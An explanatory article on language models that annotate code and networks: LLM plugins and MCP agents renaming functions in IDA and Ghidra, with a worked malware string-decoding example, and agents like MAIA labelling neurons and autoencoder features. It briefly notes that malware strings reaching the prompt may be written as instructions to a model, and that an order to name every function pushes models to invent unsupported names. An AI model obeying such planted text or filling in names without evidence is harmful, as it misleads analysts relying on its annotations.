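# Language models as annotators: naming functions in binaries and labelling components of neural networks

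## What an annotation is in a binary and in a neural network

An annotation is a name, comment, type or description attached to one place in a program or one component of a neural network. Reverse engineers write annotations when they study a compiled program without its source code, usually to analyse malware, find vulnerabilities or repair old software. Interpretability researchers write them when they try to work out what the parts of a trained network do. The work is slow in both fields, and language models now do some of it. Whether an annotation comes from a person, a fixed rule in an analysis tool or a language model, it is a claim about the thing it describes and can be wrong.

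### What compiling removes and what a decompiler restores

Programmers write source code in a language such as C, and a compiler turns it into instructions that a processor can execute. Koller and Schmidt (2026), in *REFORGE*, describe the stages as pre-processing, compilation to assembly (a readable form of machine instructions), conversion to object code, and linking. Each stage discards information that execution does not require, such as comments, most types, and the names of functions and variables. If optimisation is on, the compiler also copies the bodies of small functions into their callers, merges identical code and deletes unreachable functions. A compiler can save the original names in a separate block of debugging information, in a format called DWARF, but vendors usually remove it before release, leaving a stripped binary.

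A decompiler works in the opposite direction. *DIRE* (Lacomis, Yin and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual sequence. A disassembler converts the bytes to assembly, which a second program translates into a form that does not depend on the processor. Program analyses then recover variables, types, functions and control flow, and a code generator prints the result as C-like pseudocode. The tools that recur in this field are IDA, with its Hex-Rays decompiler, and the open-source Ghidra.

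Pseudocode approximates the original source code, and better decompilers cannot fully close the gap. Lacomis and colleagues show two C loops, one written with "for" and one with "while", that compile to the same instructions, so the binary does not show which one the programmer wrote. *A Systematic Survey of Decompilation* (Shimane, Yoda and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed 405 studies, defines decompilation as reconstructing a higher-level version of a program from the information that remains, which does not in general recover the original source.

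Small cases show the losses most clearly. Chen, Lacomis and colleagues (2021), in *Augmenting Decompiler Output with Learned Variable Names and Types*, describe a function that stores a point as a structure with two members, x and y, which the decompiler prints as an array of two numbers, `v1[2]`. Even a reader who suspects that `v1` is a point cannot tell which entry is which coordinate. *Symbol Preference Aware Generative Models for Recovering Variable Names from Stripped Binary* (2023) gives the example of a variable that its programmer had called `ip_hdrlen`, the length of a packet header. IDA prints it as `n`, a name it derives from the library functions that use the variable. Another variable comes back as `v29`, a placeholder. The name `n` is already an annotation, written by a fixed rule. It is correct, since the variable does hold a length, but it doesn't show that the length is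 a packet header's.

### What an analyst adds

Hex-Rays, the company that makes IDA, teaches annotation with a function of five ARM instructions. They load a byte from one address, store it at another, and repeat until the byte is zero. In simplified pseudocode the function looks like this:

```
int sub_4FF203A8(int a1, unsigned char *a2) {
    int v2 = a1 - 1, v3;
    do { v3 = *a2++;
         *(unsigned char *)(++v2) = v3; } while (v3);
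    return a1;
}
```

The function's name is only its address. The arguments are `a1` and `a2`, and the local variables are `v2` and `v3`. The decompiler gave `a2` the right type, a pointer to bytes, because one instruction loads a byte through it. It made `v2` a plain integer because the first operation on `v2` is a subtraction. An analyst sees that the subtraction is arithmetic on an address and corrects the type. In a follow-up post, Hex-Rays completes the identification: a function that copies bytes up to the first zero is `strcpy`, the C library's routine for copying text. After annotation the same six lines read:

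```
char *strcpy(char *dest, const char *src) {  // copies up to and including the zero byte
    char *out = dest - 1, c;
    do { c = *src++;
         *++out = c; } while (c);
    return dest;
}
```

The machine code is the same in both versions. The analyst has supplied a function name, four variable names, several types and a comment.

A type that the analyst sets takes priority over the decompiler's own, and IDA automatically carries it into other variables, so one wrong type can change pseudocode that nobody edited. A comment changes only when someone edits it, so "copies from a2 to a1" still refers to `a1` and `a2` after the analyst renames those arguments. Hex-Rays recommends comments when the analyst can't think of a good name and has only an explanation or a theory. A name has less room to express doubt, because `strcpy` looks the same whether the analyst was certain or guessing.

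IDA keeps all of this in an analysis database, a file with the extension .idb or .i64. According to Hex-Rays' *Igor's Tip of the Week #174*, the file holds a copy of the program's bytes, a library of types, and a main store of names, comments and function boundaries. The main store contains both what IDA extracted from the input and what the user added. Ghidra's documentation describes an equivalent, a program stored in a project folder, to which the analyst adds labels, references, comments, functions and data. Adding annotations in either tool does not change the executable.

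### Neurons, features and their labels

A neural network never had source code of this kind. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network performs its task well, and nobody writes down what each part is for. The basic part is the neuron, which uses simple arithmetic to turn its inputs into a number, called its activation. A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each neuron has an activation at every token. The natural way to label a neuron is to run a large body of text through the network, collect the passages where the neuron's activation is highest, called top-activating examples, and describe what they have in common.

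The inputs that activate a neuron often have nothing in common. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* reports a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron in a well-known vision model responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Even a careful annotator cannot find a short label that fits such a neuron.

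Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, therefore looked for better units to label. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a second and much simpler network that re-expresses the activations of the first. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, give the standard form:

```
f  = ReLU(W_enc · x + b_enc)
x' = W_dec · f + b_dec
```

Here x is the list of activations at one layer and f is a much longer list. The W and b terms are numbers learned in training, and ReLU replaces every negative value with zero. The autoencoder is trained to make x' close to x while keeping most of f at zero, and typically fewer than 1% of the entries are nonzero on any input. Each entry of f is a feature, which corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, or a weighted combination of many neurons. Anthropic's researchers split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000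 features this way, including features for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A human evaluator who did not know which were features and which were neurons found the features much easier to interpret.

An autoencoder's features come without names. Kim and colleagues give two examples of how to infer a label from the evidence. If a feature is active on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", the label is mathematics. If it is active on "freind", "adress" and "recieve", the label is misspellings, whatever the words mean. A single autoencoder commonly has between 16,384 and 262,144 features, too many for people to read, so researchers have a language model write the labels from the evidence.

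Neuronpedia, a public website for inspecting features, has a page for feature 20156 of the 131,072 in an autoencoder for layer 9 of Google's Gemma 2 9B model. The page shows two labels and names the method that produced each. GPT-4o mini wrote "references to a dashboard interface or related components in code", and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote "dashboard". The page also lists the ten output words or word pieces that the feature promotes most. Six are forms of "dashboard", and the other four are "Dash" or "DASH". The feature is active on about three in 100,000 tokens. Unlike the shorter label, the longer one restricts the feature to software, but the listed output words don't support that restriction.

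### One-shot labelling and agents

Both labels came from one-shot labelling, in which a program assembles a fixed set of evidence, sends it to a language model and stores the answer. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes the version that OpenAI researchers published in 2023. The researchers ran 50,000 text samples through the network and showed the 20 with the highest activations to GPT-4, which wrote a short explanation. One-shot labelling of binaries follows the same pattern. For *Decompiling the Synergy* (2026), a study of reverse engineers, Basque, Doria and colleagues built an IDA plugin whose prompts contained a task description, an output format, a small example and the pseudocode of one function.

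The model works only from the evidence it is given, so the choice of evidence limits the label. Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, reports a feature that a one-shot method labelled "citation numbers", even though a strong model of the time wrote the label. A second one-shot method added a list of the tokens that came immediately after each peak in activation. All of them were the number 8, and the new label was "say 8". The feature concerned the next token, and the first method had drawn attention to the wrong place. *Announcing Neuronpedia platform for accelerating research* warns that top-activating examples can also mislead. They show only the strongest responses, and a feature may respond more weakly to something quite different.

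A language model becomes an agent, able to gather information for itself, when a surrounding program lets it make tool calls. The model writes a structured request that names a tool and its arguments, the program executes the request and returns the result, and the model decides on its next step. With IDA or Ghidra, the tools are operations such as "decompile" and "rename", and the requests usually travel over the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to software. With a neural network, the tools run experiments. MIT CSAIL's *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024) presents MAIA, an agent that generates and edits images to see what changes a neuron's activation. The paper criticizes earlier automated labelling for producing one-shot hypotheses from a limited set of inputs.

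### Where programs and networks differ

A function in a binary usually had a name in the source code, chosen by its programmer. Researchers can use this to create ground truth, an independent record of the right answer. Lacomis and colleagues compiled open-source C programs with debugging information and decompiled them, so that the original names appeared in the output. They then stripped the same binaries, decompiled them again and matched the variables in the two versions by the addresses of the instructions that use them. This gave them more than three million functions with known variable names.

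The method has limits. Koller and Schmidt compiled 15 small C programs at four levels of optimisation and found 220 functions they could evaluate at the lowest level but only 132 at the highest. The compiler had merged the rest into other functions or removed them, and those that remained were simpler than average. A function can also have several good names. When Basque and colleagues graded function names, they accepted `handle_connection` where the source had `handle_request`. Ground truth of this kind exists only for binaries built from known source, so it can measure an annotator's accuracy only on such programs. An analyst with an unfamiliar piece of malware has no original names to compare against, but can still check a proposed name against the instructions, as a reader can check `strcpy` against five of them.

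Unlike a function, whose original name can be preserved by a compiler setting, a feature never had a name. Kim and colleagues list this first among the obstacles to checking labels. It is also not settled whether a feature is a natural unit. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) describes a feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, that became three features in a larger autoencoder: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ASCII text. A correct label for the original feature therefore has no single counterpart in the larger autoencoder.

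Two autoencoders of the same size can also learn different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in the random numbers they started from. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same close match in the other autoencoder by two measures of similarity. For Llama 3 8B, 30% of the 131,000 features were shared. For Pythia 160M, a much smaller model, 42% were. Some unshared features were still intelligible. For example, one autoencoder had a feature for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1 on a test of label quality. The nearest feature in the other autoencoder responded to fragments inside longer words.

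Anthropic had earlier described its features as largely universal across models. Scale and design may partly explain the disagreement, since Paulo and Belrose found more overlap in smaller autoencoders and in those with the older ReLU design. A feature label means little without naming its model, layer and autoencoder. Compiler optimisation can also blur a function's boundaries, but they do not change with the analyst's choice of random seed.

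Experiments are easy to run on a neural network, which is a large advantage for its annotator. Anthropic's researchers point out that they can record every neuron at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and test the response to any input. Reverse engineers can also run a program, which they call dynamic analysis, but much of their work is static, meaning that they read the code without executing it. Malware may be dangerous to run, and firmware may need hardware that the analyst does not have. Basque and colleagues studied only static work and gave their 48 participants no debugger. The annotator of a binary therefore tends to have few experiments to draw on, but usually has a complete text to read, and a network has no readable text.

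### Why a label matters

People write labels so that others can skip the evidence. Lin says a label lets a reader understand a feature quickly without going through its top activations, but that automatic labels often fail. A reader who has skipped the evidence will find it hard to notice when a label is wrong.

Software relies on labels in the same way. Neuronpedia lets researchers search more than 50 million features and other vectors by how similar their label text is to a query, so a researcher who searches for a topic may never see a relevant feature with a wrong label. In a binary, a function's name appears in the pseudocode of every function that calls it. A person or language model reading a caller's pseudocode finds the called function's name there, but not its code.

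There is some evidence that ready-made names also change how closely people read. In the study by Basque and colleagues, participants who recovered more names, types and comments by hand tended to understand the program better, but the number that the language model created directly was not related to understanding. The researchers suggest that analysts have to commit to a hypothesis about what the code does when they choose a name themselves, but not when they are given one. The finding is a correlation, and more skilled analysts may simply write more names. However, three participants spent far longer than average on the relevant functions and still reported a buffer overflow, a type of memory error, that a model had suggested but that did not exist.

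## Connecting a language model to IDA or Ghidra to rename and comment

The first plugins did one-shot labelling. An analyst selected a function, the plugin sent the function's pseudocode to a language model, and the reply came back as a comment or a list of new variable names. The best known is Gepetto, a Python script for IDA. Its entry in Hex-Rays' plugin directory, *Gepetto* (2022), gives the release date as 4 December 2022, four days after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The analyst presses one key combination for an explanation of the function on screen and another for better variable names. Pass the SALT's *Gepetto*, a summary of a 2023 conference talk, puts the cost at about a dollar a day with OpenAI's davinci-003 model.

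Olivia Lucca Fraser, at the security company Tenable, wrote a counterpart for Ghidra called G-3PO. *Harnessing Large Language Models* (Richards, 2023) describes it as annotating decompiled code with models from OpenAI or Anthropic. Later plugins differed mainly in the model they used. Atredis' *aiDAPal* uses a model fine-tuned on Hex-Rays pseudocode. The model runs on the analyst's own computer, so the code under study stays there. DAILA, the plugin in the study by Basque and colleagues, is another plugin of this kind.

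Explaining a function is easier to automate than renaming its variables, because a plugin can paste an explanation into a comment unchanged but has to parse a list of names and match each one to a variable. Gepetto supports Mixtral 8x22B, an open-weight model, for explanations only. The more serious limit was that the model was not given the code of any functions that the selected function called.

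### Bridges between the model and the analysis tool

With a tool-protocol bridge, the model can ask for that code itself. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024, and developers connected it to IDA and Ghidra in 2025. Talos, the threat research group of the network company Cisco, explained the parts in a trial from July 2025. The analyst types into a client, such as a coding agent or a chat application. A server offers tools, each with a name, a description and a list of arguments. The client puts the tool descriptions into the prompt together with the analyst's request, and the model answers with text or with a tool call, whose core looks like this:

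```
{"name": "decompile",
 "arguments": {"addr": "0x180001A40", "database": "sample"}}
```

The client adds each result to the prompt, so the prompt grows as the analysis continues. This makes each further step more expensive if the analyst uses a commercial model. Talos found that when the model runs on the analyst's own machine, the software may cut off part of a long prompt, and the model then stops following its instructions or hallucinates.

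Most bridges have two parts, as in 13bm's *GhidraMCP*, one of several projects with that name. An extension inside Ghidra listens on a local port. A separate program exchanges MCP messages with the client and forwards each call to the extension, which carries it out through Ghidra's programming interface. For IDA, Duncan Ogilvie (mrexodia) wrote ida-pro-mcp, and his *IDA Pro MCP* documents its tools. The open-source analysis framework angr has a graphical program, angr-management, with a built-in MCP server. The analyst starts the server from a menu, as angr's *MCP Server* explains, and the pseudocode on screen changes while the agent works.

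In June and July 2026, Hex-Rays' *What's new?* (2026) still pointed users to a community-maintained server for connecting models to IDA. Hex-Rays has since released an official server, which is free, open source and works with any model, and mrexodia now recommends it over ida-pro-mcp. The company also offers an add-on called Assist, which the product list in Hex-Rays' *IDA 9.5 Is Here* describes as "An agent that reverse engineers alongside you." Hex-Rays has bought a company called HexAI and plans to launch an agentic platform with IDA technology in early 2027.

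Binary Ninja, a commercial competitor of IDA, has an assistant called Sidekick. By default, an analyst who opens a file in *Sidekick 26.1* first sees a conversation with a lead agent. *GhidraMCP* is independent of the NSA, the US agency that develops Ghidra.

Interest reaches well beyond professional analysts. Reverse Engineer Anything is an open-source project that connects coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex to Ghidra, IDA and Hopper. It has more than 200,000 stars on GitHub, according to InfoQ's *Reverse Engineer Anything Project Brings AI Agents to Binary Analysis* (2026).

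### One request, from raw pseudocode to a finished name

Malicious programs often store their text scrambled and unscramble it only when they need it, so that a search of the file does not reveal it. Suppose an analyst has such a program open in IDA and asks an agent to find the function that unscrambles the text, name it and add a comment. The program is invented, but the agent's tools are from ida-pro-mcp.

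The agent begins with `list_funcs`, which returns the functions in the database. Most still have names made from their addresses. It asks for the pseudocode of a short one with `decompile`:

```
__int64 __fastcall sub_180001A40(__int64 a1, __int64 a2, int a3)
{
  int i;
  for ( i = 0; i < a3; ++i )
    *(_BYTE *)(a1 + i) = *(_BYTE *)(a2 + i) ^ (i + 90);
  return a1;
}
```

The loop reads bytes one at a time from the address `a2`, combines each with a key using exclusive or (XOR), and stores the result at `a1`. XOR, written `^`, flips the bits of one number wherever the other has a 1. The key is 90 for the first byte, 91 for the second, and so on.

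XOR undoes itself, so the same routine turns readable text into scrambled text and back again. Nothing in the function's body settles whether it encodes or decodes, and a one-shot plugin would have to guess. The agent can look at the callers. It calls `xrefs_to`, which lists the function's cross-references, meaning the places in the program that refer to it. There are six calls. The agent decompiles the function that contains the first and finds these two lines:

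```
sub_180001A40(v4, &unk_180004020, 8);
WinExec(v4, 0);
```

`WinExec` is a Windows function that starts a program, and it needs a readable command. The routine must therefore be decoding. The agent fetches the eight stored bytes with `get_bytes` and tries its reading of the loop in Python:

```
enc = bytes.fromhex("39 36 38 73 3B 27 05 61")
bytes(b ^ ((90 + i) & 0xFF) for i, b in enumerate(enc))
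# result: b'cmd.exe\x00'
```

The output is `cmd.exe`, the Windows command prompt, followed by a terminating zero byte. If an agent had missed that the key changes and used 90 for every byte, it would have got `clb)a}_;`, in which only the first letter is right.

Now the agent writes to the database. It corrects the types with `set_type`, changes the names of the function and its variables with `rename`, and adds a comment with `set_comments`. The analyst sees this:

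```
// Decodes len bytes from src into dst.
// Byte i is XORed with the low 8 bits of (90 + i). 90 = 0x5A.
// Checked on unk_180004020: gives "cmd.exe" and a zero byte.
char *__fastcall decode_string_xor(char *dst, const unsigned char *src, int len)
{
  int i;
  for ( i = 0; i < len; ++i )
    dst[i] = src[i] ^ (i + 90);
  return dst;
}
```

The comment describes the operation and records the check. If the five remaining calls all produce text, the agent can write each decoded string as a comment beside its call, and the word "string" in the name is justified. If one of them produces an encryption key, `decode_buffer_xor` would be a better name.

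### Which tools read, write and execute

The agent in the example used tools with very different powers. The table sorts some of those that mrexodia, *GhidraMCP* and angr list.

| Effect | ida-pro-mcp | GhidraMCP | angr-management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the analysis | `list_funcs`, `decompile`, `xrefs_to`, `get_bytes` | `list_functions`, `decompile_function`, `get_xrefs_to`, `list_strings` | `list_functions`, `get_decompilation`, `get_xrefs`, `get_strings` |
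| Writes annotations | `rename`, `set_comments`, `set_type` | `rename_function`, `set_decompiler_comment`, `set_function_prototype` | `rename_function`, `set_comment`, `set_variable_type` |
| Changes the program's bytes | `patch`, `patch_asm`, `put_int` | `patch_bytes` | none listed |
| Executes code | `py_eval`, debugger tools | `emulate_function` | none listed |

Tools that only read can waste money, but they leave the database unchanged. An analyst who notices a wrong name can change it back. A patch is more dangerous to the annotations, even though it normally alters only the database's copy of the program. Every later decompilation shows the altered code, so the agent may then describe instructions that the original file does not contain.

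The tool `py_eval` runs any Python script inside IDA. It can do everything the other tools do and anything else Python can do on that computer, including deleting files and opening network connections. An analyst who wants a read-only agent has to switch it off along with the tools that make changes. The headings in a bridge's documentation don't reliably show which tools those are. For example, *GhidraMCP* has a group headed "Mutation" but lists `patch_bytes` under advanced analysis and `create_memory_block` under embedded security. Malware adds another risk, because the program's strings go into the prompt and its author may have written some of them as instructions to a model.

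Some experienced users nevertheless recommend scripts, because one script can replace a long series of calls. An agent could decode all six strings in one step, and only the results would enter the prompt. Hex-Rays reports that the Code Mode of its server uses about 20% fewer tokens. An agent can also work without a server. Hex-Rays' *Agentic IDA with idalib* describes how the agent writes a Python script, runs it against the binary through idalib, IDA's library for use without a window, and reads the output. In *Claude Code skills for IDA*, a thread on the Hex-Rays forum, a contributor recommends this approach and links to an essay arguing that a server needs code rather than 30 tools. The thread also lists the commands for installing Hex-Rays' plugins for Claude Code, and the command for the plugin that evaluates code is labelled "unsafe".

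An open port is a separate security risk. By default, *GhidraMCP* and angr accept connections only from the same computer and don't require a password. Both offer a secret key, which is worth setting if other people use the machine or untrusted programs run on it, and essential if the port is open to a network.

### The order of work within a binary

An agent uses its earlier names as evidence for later ones, so the order of work affects the result. ioma8's *LLM assisted reverse engineering* (November 2026) describes a practitioner's routine that begins by identifying the file type, platform and build, and choosing a decompiler to match. The agent documents its findings as it works. ioma8 adds that current models do fairly well with disassembly alone, which helps with processors that no decompiler supports.

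Obfuscation comes next, meaning whatever the program's author has done to make the code hard to read. mrexodia warns that language models perform badly on obfuscated code and advises analysts to remove it first, automatically if possible. The list covers five measures:

- string encryption, as in the example
- import hashing, where the program looks up system functions by a number computed from their names
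- control-flow flattening, which replaces a function's ordinary branches with a loop that picks the next block of code
- encryption of the code itself
- tricks that make decompilers fail

`WinExec` and "cmd.exe" give a model two strong clues to what a function does. If both are hidden, the model has only arithmetic to work from. The advice is difficult to follow because someone has to understand the scrambling before removing it, but an agent can do that too. In the example, the agent should name the decoding routine first, then decode all six strings before naming the functions that use them.

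Many programs contain a lot of library code, which the analyst can identify without a model. FLIRT, a component of IDA, compares each function's bytes with patterns from known libraries. Lumina, a Hex-Rays service, looks functions up in a database of names and comments from other users. mrexodia recommends using one of them before the model starts. A signature match uses no tokens and gives the function's real name from the library, which also makes its callers easier to read. Matches can be wrong, especially for very short functions, since different source code can compile to the same few bytes. Lumina's user-written entries can also contain mistakes, and each lookup sends information about the program to a server. Hex-Rays sells a private version for organisations that cannot accept that.

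The agent can then work upwards from called functions to their callers. When it reaches a caller, the pseudocode shows a name such as `decode_string_xor` instead of an address. This order suits an analyst who wants the whole binary named. However, the agent spends time on small helper functions that may not matter, and one wrong name near the bottom can mislead it about everything above. The order is also imperfect, because functions that call each other in a circle have no lowest member and the call graph may lack calls made through pointers.

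Working downwards from the entry point, or from a function that interests the analyst, is more efficient when the question is narrow. The agent has the context of each function it reaches and can ignore the rest of the program. But it reaches callers while most of the functions they call are still unnamed, so its first names for the callers are guesses. An agent can combine the two approaches by following the calls down and naming the functions on the way back up. The first of three prompts that Talos tried comes close to this, instructing the model to start at the entry point and follow the calls to understand their context.

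Talos ran its prompts through ida-pro-mcp on an old IcedID malware sample with about 37 functions. It compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a commercial model from early 2025, with Devstral, a model small enough to run on a desktop computer.

| Request | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Devstral on a desktop |
|---|---|---|
| Work down from the entry point | 13 functions, 18 min, $2.91 | 4 functions, 23 min |
| Explain one function | 1 function, 4 min, $1.09 | 4 functions, 18 min |
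| Name all remaining functions | 20 functions, 11 min, $13.24 | 30 functions, 46 min, several runs |

Claude cost about 22 cents per function for the first request and 66 cents for the third. Much of the rise probably came from Talos sending all three requests in one conversation, so that the third included the earlier results. Starting a new conversation for each stage would avoid this. The agent could still read the names and comments in the database, but it would lose anything it had worked out and not written down. The prices are dated, and ioma8 now mostly uses DeepSeek v4.1 Flash, which the post describes as fast and cheap.

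The model should use a tool for arithmetic at every stage. Both sample prompts on the page by mrexodia include the instruction "NEVER convert number bases yourself" and direct the model to a tool called `int_convert`. The page describes conversion between integers and bytes as especially error-prone. In the decoding routine, a model that copied the decimal 90 into a comment as 0x90 would give the wrong key, since 90 is 0x5A in hexadecimal. A decompiler may also print text as a number, such as 1702389038 for the four characters ".exe", because the processor stores the lowest byte first. A tool converts such a number correctly every time, with little computation.

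The wording of the prompt can also bias the names. Talos did not tell the models that the file was malicious, because a model given this information treated every function as malicious. Malware also contains plenty of ordinary code for copying text and managing memory.

### Writing directly or only proposing

The sample prompts from mrexodia and the three from Talos all tell the model to write straight into the database. Working upwards from callees to callers depends on this, because a function's new name helps explain its callers only once it appears in their pseudocode. Direct writing is also the only practical choice when a binary has thousands of functions and nobody has time to approve each name. The drawback is that the model then reads its own mistakes as evidence. One of the sample prompts tells it not to rely on "old, incorrect comments", but it can identify those only by rechecking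 the code.

When a plugin only proposes names, the analyst sees each one before it enters the database. GhidrAssist, a plugin for Ghidra, and IDAssist, its counterpart for IDA by the same developer, can explain a function in a side panel and suggest new names for functions and variables. Proposals suit a small number of important functions, where a wrong name would do the most damage. Basque and colleagues studied how carefully people read such suggestions.

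As a compromise, angr-management lets the agent write directly but shows the analyst each call's time, tool, arguments, duration and success in a panel called MCP History. angr also lets the agent save the whole analysis to a new file, and does not overwrite an existing file unless the call explicitly allows it. Letting the agent work on a copy is a simple precaution in any of these programs, because the analyst can go back to the original database if the results are bad.

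Talos had its models begin every new function name with `VIBE_` to show which names came from a model. The prefix also marked functions as finished, because the third prompt restricted the model to functions whose names still began with `sub_`.

### With a window open or unattended

The official server from Hex-Rays can attach to a database the analyst has open, or start IDA in the background if none is open. The bridge by mrexodia does the same and by default keeps up to four databases open. Each tool call has to specify its database, so that a name meant for one program does not end up in another. Hobbyists can work this way too, since Hex-Rays' *IDA 9.4 Release* added idalib to the cheaper Home edition.

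An analyst who watches the model work can step in early. For example, a wrong structure type spreads into every function that uses the structure, so it is much easier to correct after ten functions than after a thousand. Unattended work makes sense for a large binary or a large collection of files, where nobody was going to read every function. Commercial tools have moved toward unattended work. Binary Ninja's *Sidekick 5.0* (2025) introduced an assistant that works on tasks unsupervised and keeps its findings in a notebook that the analyst can edit.

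Some experts no longer open a decompiler. In Hex-Rays' *LLMs Have Reshaped How We Think About Decompilation and Collaboration*, Zion Basque, who led the study of analysts, describes a qualifying round for the 2026 hacking contest at the DEF CON conference. Basque opened a binary in IDA out of habit, then noticed that nobody else on the team had a decompiler open.

Unattended agents can stop too soon. In the Talos trial, the desktop model kept stopping after about a dozen functions and had to be told in the third prompt that the function list is paged and that it should continue to the last page. A short script outside the model is more dependable, since it can count the functions that still have `sub_` names and restart the agent until none are left.

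However, zero unnamed functions is a dangerous target. The third prompt ordered the model not to stop until it had completed every function, and a model given that order will name even functions whose purpose the evidence does not show. An agent should be free to keep the `sub_` name in such cases and add a comment saying what it found and what is missing.

### Testing a guess by running code

Some bridges now let the agent execute code. *GhidraMCP*, for example, has a tool called `emulate_function`. An emulator is software that imitates a processor, so it can run one function on chosen inputs without starting the program. For the decoding routine, the agent would place the eight scrambled bytes in the emulator's memory, run the loop and read the output. This would run the actual instructions, whereas the Python check in the example tested the agent's own version of the routine. The difference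 matters little when the right answer is recognisable text, but much more for something like a checksum, where a misreading produces a number that looks as plausible as the correct one. Emulation is harder when a function calls the operating system, because the emulator has to supply a realistic result.

Live debugging runs the real program and pauses it at chosen points. The debugger tools in mrexodia's ida-pro-mcp are off by default, and users turn them on by adding a setting to the server's address. An agent can then set a breakpoint just after each call to the decoding routine, let the program run, and read the decoded text from memory. This works even if the program computes the scrambled bytes as it runs, so that `get_bytes` can't fetch them from the file. But the debugger shows only the code that runs, and malware may behave differently if it detects a debugger. Malware also has to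 be run on an isolated machine. The bridge makes that easier because, as Talos points out, IDA and the server can be on a restricted computer while the model runs elsewhere.

A successful run supports a name only to the extent that the input could have exposed a mistake. If the scrambled text in the example had been one letter long, the wrong version, which uses 90 as a constant key, would also have decoded it correctly. The agent needs an input on which the competing explanations give different results. In this example, two bytes are enough.

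## Having an agent run experiments to label a network component

An agent that labels a neuron has to run the network on chosen inputs, because a network has no pseudocode to read, whereas running code is optional for an agent in IDA or Ghidra. The agent gives the network an input, measures the neuron's activation, changes the input and measures again. MAIA, an MIT agent from 2024, established this approach, and later agents have mostly tried to fix its weaknesses.

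### From captions to experiments

The same group had introduced an automatic labeller called MILAN in 2022. MIT CSAIL describes it as a captioner. People wrote descriptions of what neurons respond to, about 60,000 in all, and the researchers trained a model on them to describe new neurons. MILAN looks at the image regions that activate a neuron most and, as Atkinson and Feucht explain, chooses the description with the highest pointwise mutual information:

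```
score(d) = log p(d | regions) - log p(d)
```

The first term is high when description d fits the regions. The second term penalises descriptions that would fit almost any picture, such as "an object".

MILAN labels a neuron in one shot, so it cannot separate features that always appear together in the images it uses. If every top image shows a dog on grass, the neuron may respond to the dog, to the grass or only to the combination. Someone who can run experiments would make a picture of a dog on sand and check whether the neuron still responds.

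In 2023 the group had a language model plan and run the experiments. MIT CSAIL's *AI agents help explain other AI systems* describes this "automated interpretability agent", which tested anything from a single neuron to a whole model. The agent worked only with text, and MAIA added images and a library of tools.

### MAIA's tools

MAIA combines GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023 that accepts images, with a small Python library. The prompt contains the library's documentation and a task, such as describing one neuron. GPT-4V replies with short programs that call the library's functions. MIT CSAIL lists these:

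| Function | What it does |
|---|---|
| `dataset_exemplars` | Fetches the 15 images from ImageNet, a large photo collection, that activate the neuron most |
| `text2image` | Generates new images from written prompts, using Stable Diffusion |
| `edit_images` | Alters an image according to an instruction, using InstructPix2Pix |
| `neuron` | Measures the neuron's activation on each image and highlights the region responsible |
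| `describe_images`, `summarize_images` | Ask a fresh copy of GPT-4V what an image shows, or what several have in common |
| `log_experiment` | Saves results for use in later steps |

The fresh copy of GPT-4V is not shown the agent's hypotheses, which is meant to limit confirmation bias, the tendency to read results as support for what one already believes. The log has a different weakness. MAIA chooses which results to save, and any it leaves out, including ambiguous ones, cannot affect the label later.

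### One neuron, from first guess to label

MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models* describes how MAIA studied one neuron. MAIA first fetched the images that activated the neuron most, which showed people in formal clothes and close-ups of chins and necks. It formed three hypotheses: the neuron responds to facial expressions, to chins or to neckties. The images fit all three, since a photograph of someone in a tie usually includes a chin and an expression.

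The agent needs pictures in which one of these changes and the others stay the same. In MAIA's format, with invented prompts, such an experiment could look like this:

```
def run_experiment(system, tools):
    faces = ["portrait of a man with an open collar"] * 3
    edits = ["change the neutral expression to a laugh",
             "replace the bare chin with a thick beard",
             "replace the open collar with a bow tie"]
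    images, titles = tools.edit_images(faces, edits)
    activations, masked = system.neuron(images)
    tools.log_experiment(activations, masked, titles, "")
```

The function returns each original next to its edited version so the agent can compare them. A neuron for chins should respond less once a beard hides the chin, and a neuron for ties should respond more to the bow tie. The edits use "replace" and "change" because the library's documentation warns against "remove", which the editing model often fails to carry out.

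In MAIA's experiment, adding a bow tie to a picture of a face increased the neuron's response. The chin and the expression were already in the picture, so neither explains the increase. The result supports a label such as "neckties and bow ties".

One successful edit does not show how broadly the label applies. The neuron might respond to ties only on people, or to anything tight around a neck. Another experiment in the MAIA paper puts a bow tie on a pet and on a child to test whether the wearer matters. MAIA's instructions are to keep experimenting until it has proved or disproved all its hypotheses, then write a longer description and a short label. If the neuron responds to unrelated things, the description should list them all, joined by "OR".

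### MAIA against a captioner and human experts

Nobody knows the right label for a real neuron, so the researchers tested whether a label predicts activations on new images. They took 100 neurons from each of three vision models: ResNet-152, which classifies photographs; DINO, which learned from images without labels; and CLIP's image encoder, which learned to match pictures with text. MILAN and MAIA labelled all 300 neurons. Eight interpretability researchers labelled a quarter of them, using MAIA's instructions and tools. They used a median of 7 interactions per neuron, and as many as 39 for difficult neurons.

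For a label such as "intricate masks", a fresh copy of GPT-4 writes seven prompts for images that should activate the neuron, such as a Venetian mask, and seven for unrelated images, such as a red bus. Each neuron has three labels, from MILAN, MAIA and a human, so it gets 42 prompts. For each label, another copy of GPT-4 then picks the seven prompts that fit the label best and the seven that fit it least. An image generator draws the chosen prompts, and the researchers measure the neuron's activations.

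Pooling the prompts helps to expose incomplete labels. MIT CSAIL gives the example of a neuron that responds to trains or dogs but has a label that covers only trains. One of the other labels may lead to a prompt about dogs, and the resulting image can activate the neuron strongly even though it doesn't fit the trains label. If all three labels miss the dogs, the pool probably contains no dogs and the test cannot reveal the omission.

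In the first version of this evaluation, the images that fit the labels produced these average activations:

| Network | MILAN | MAIA | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
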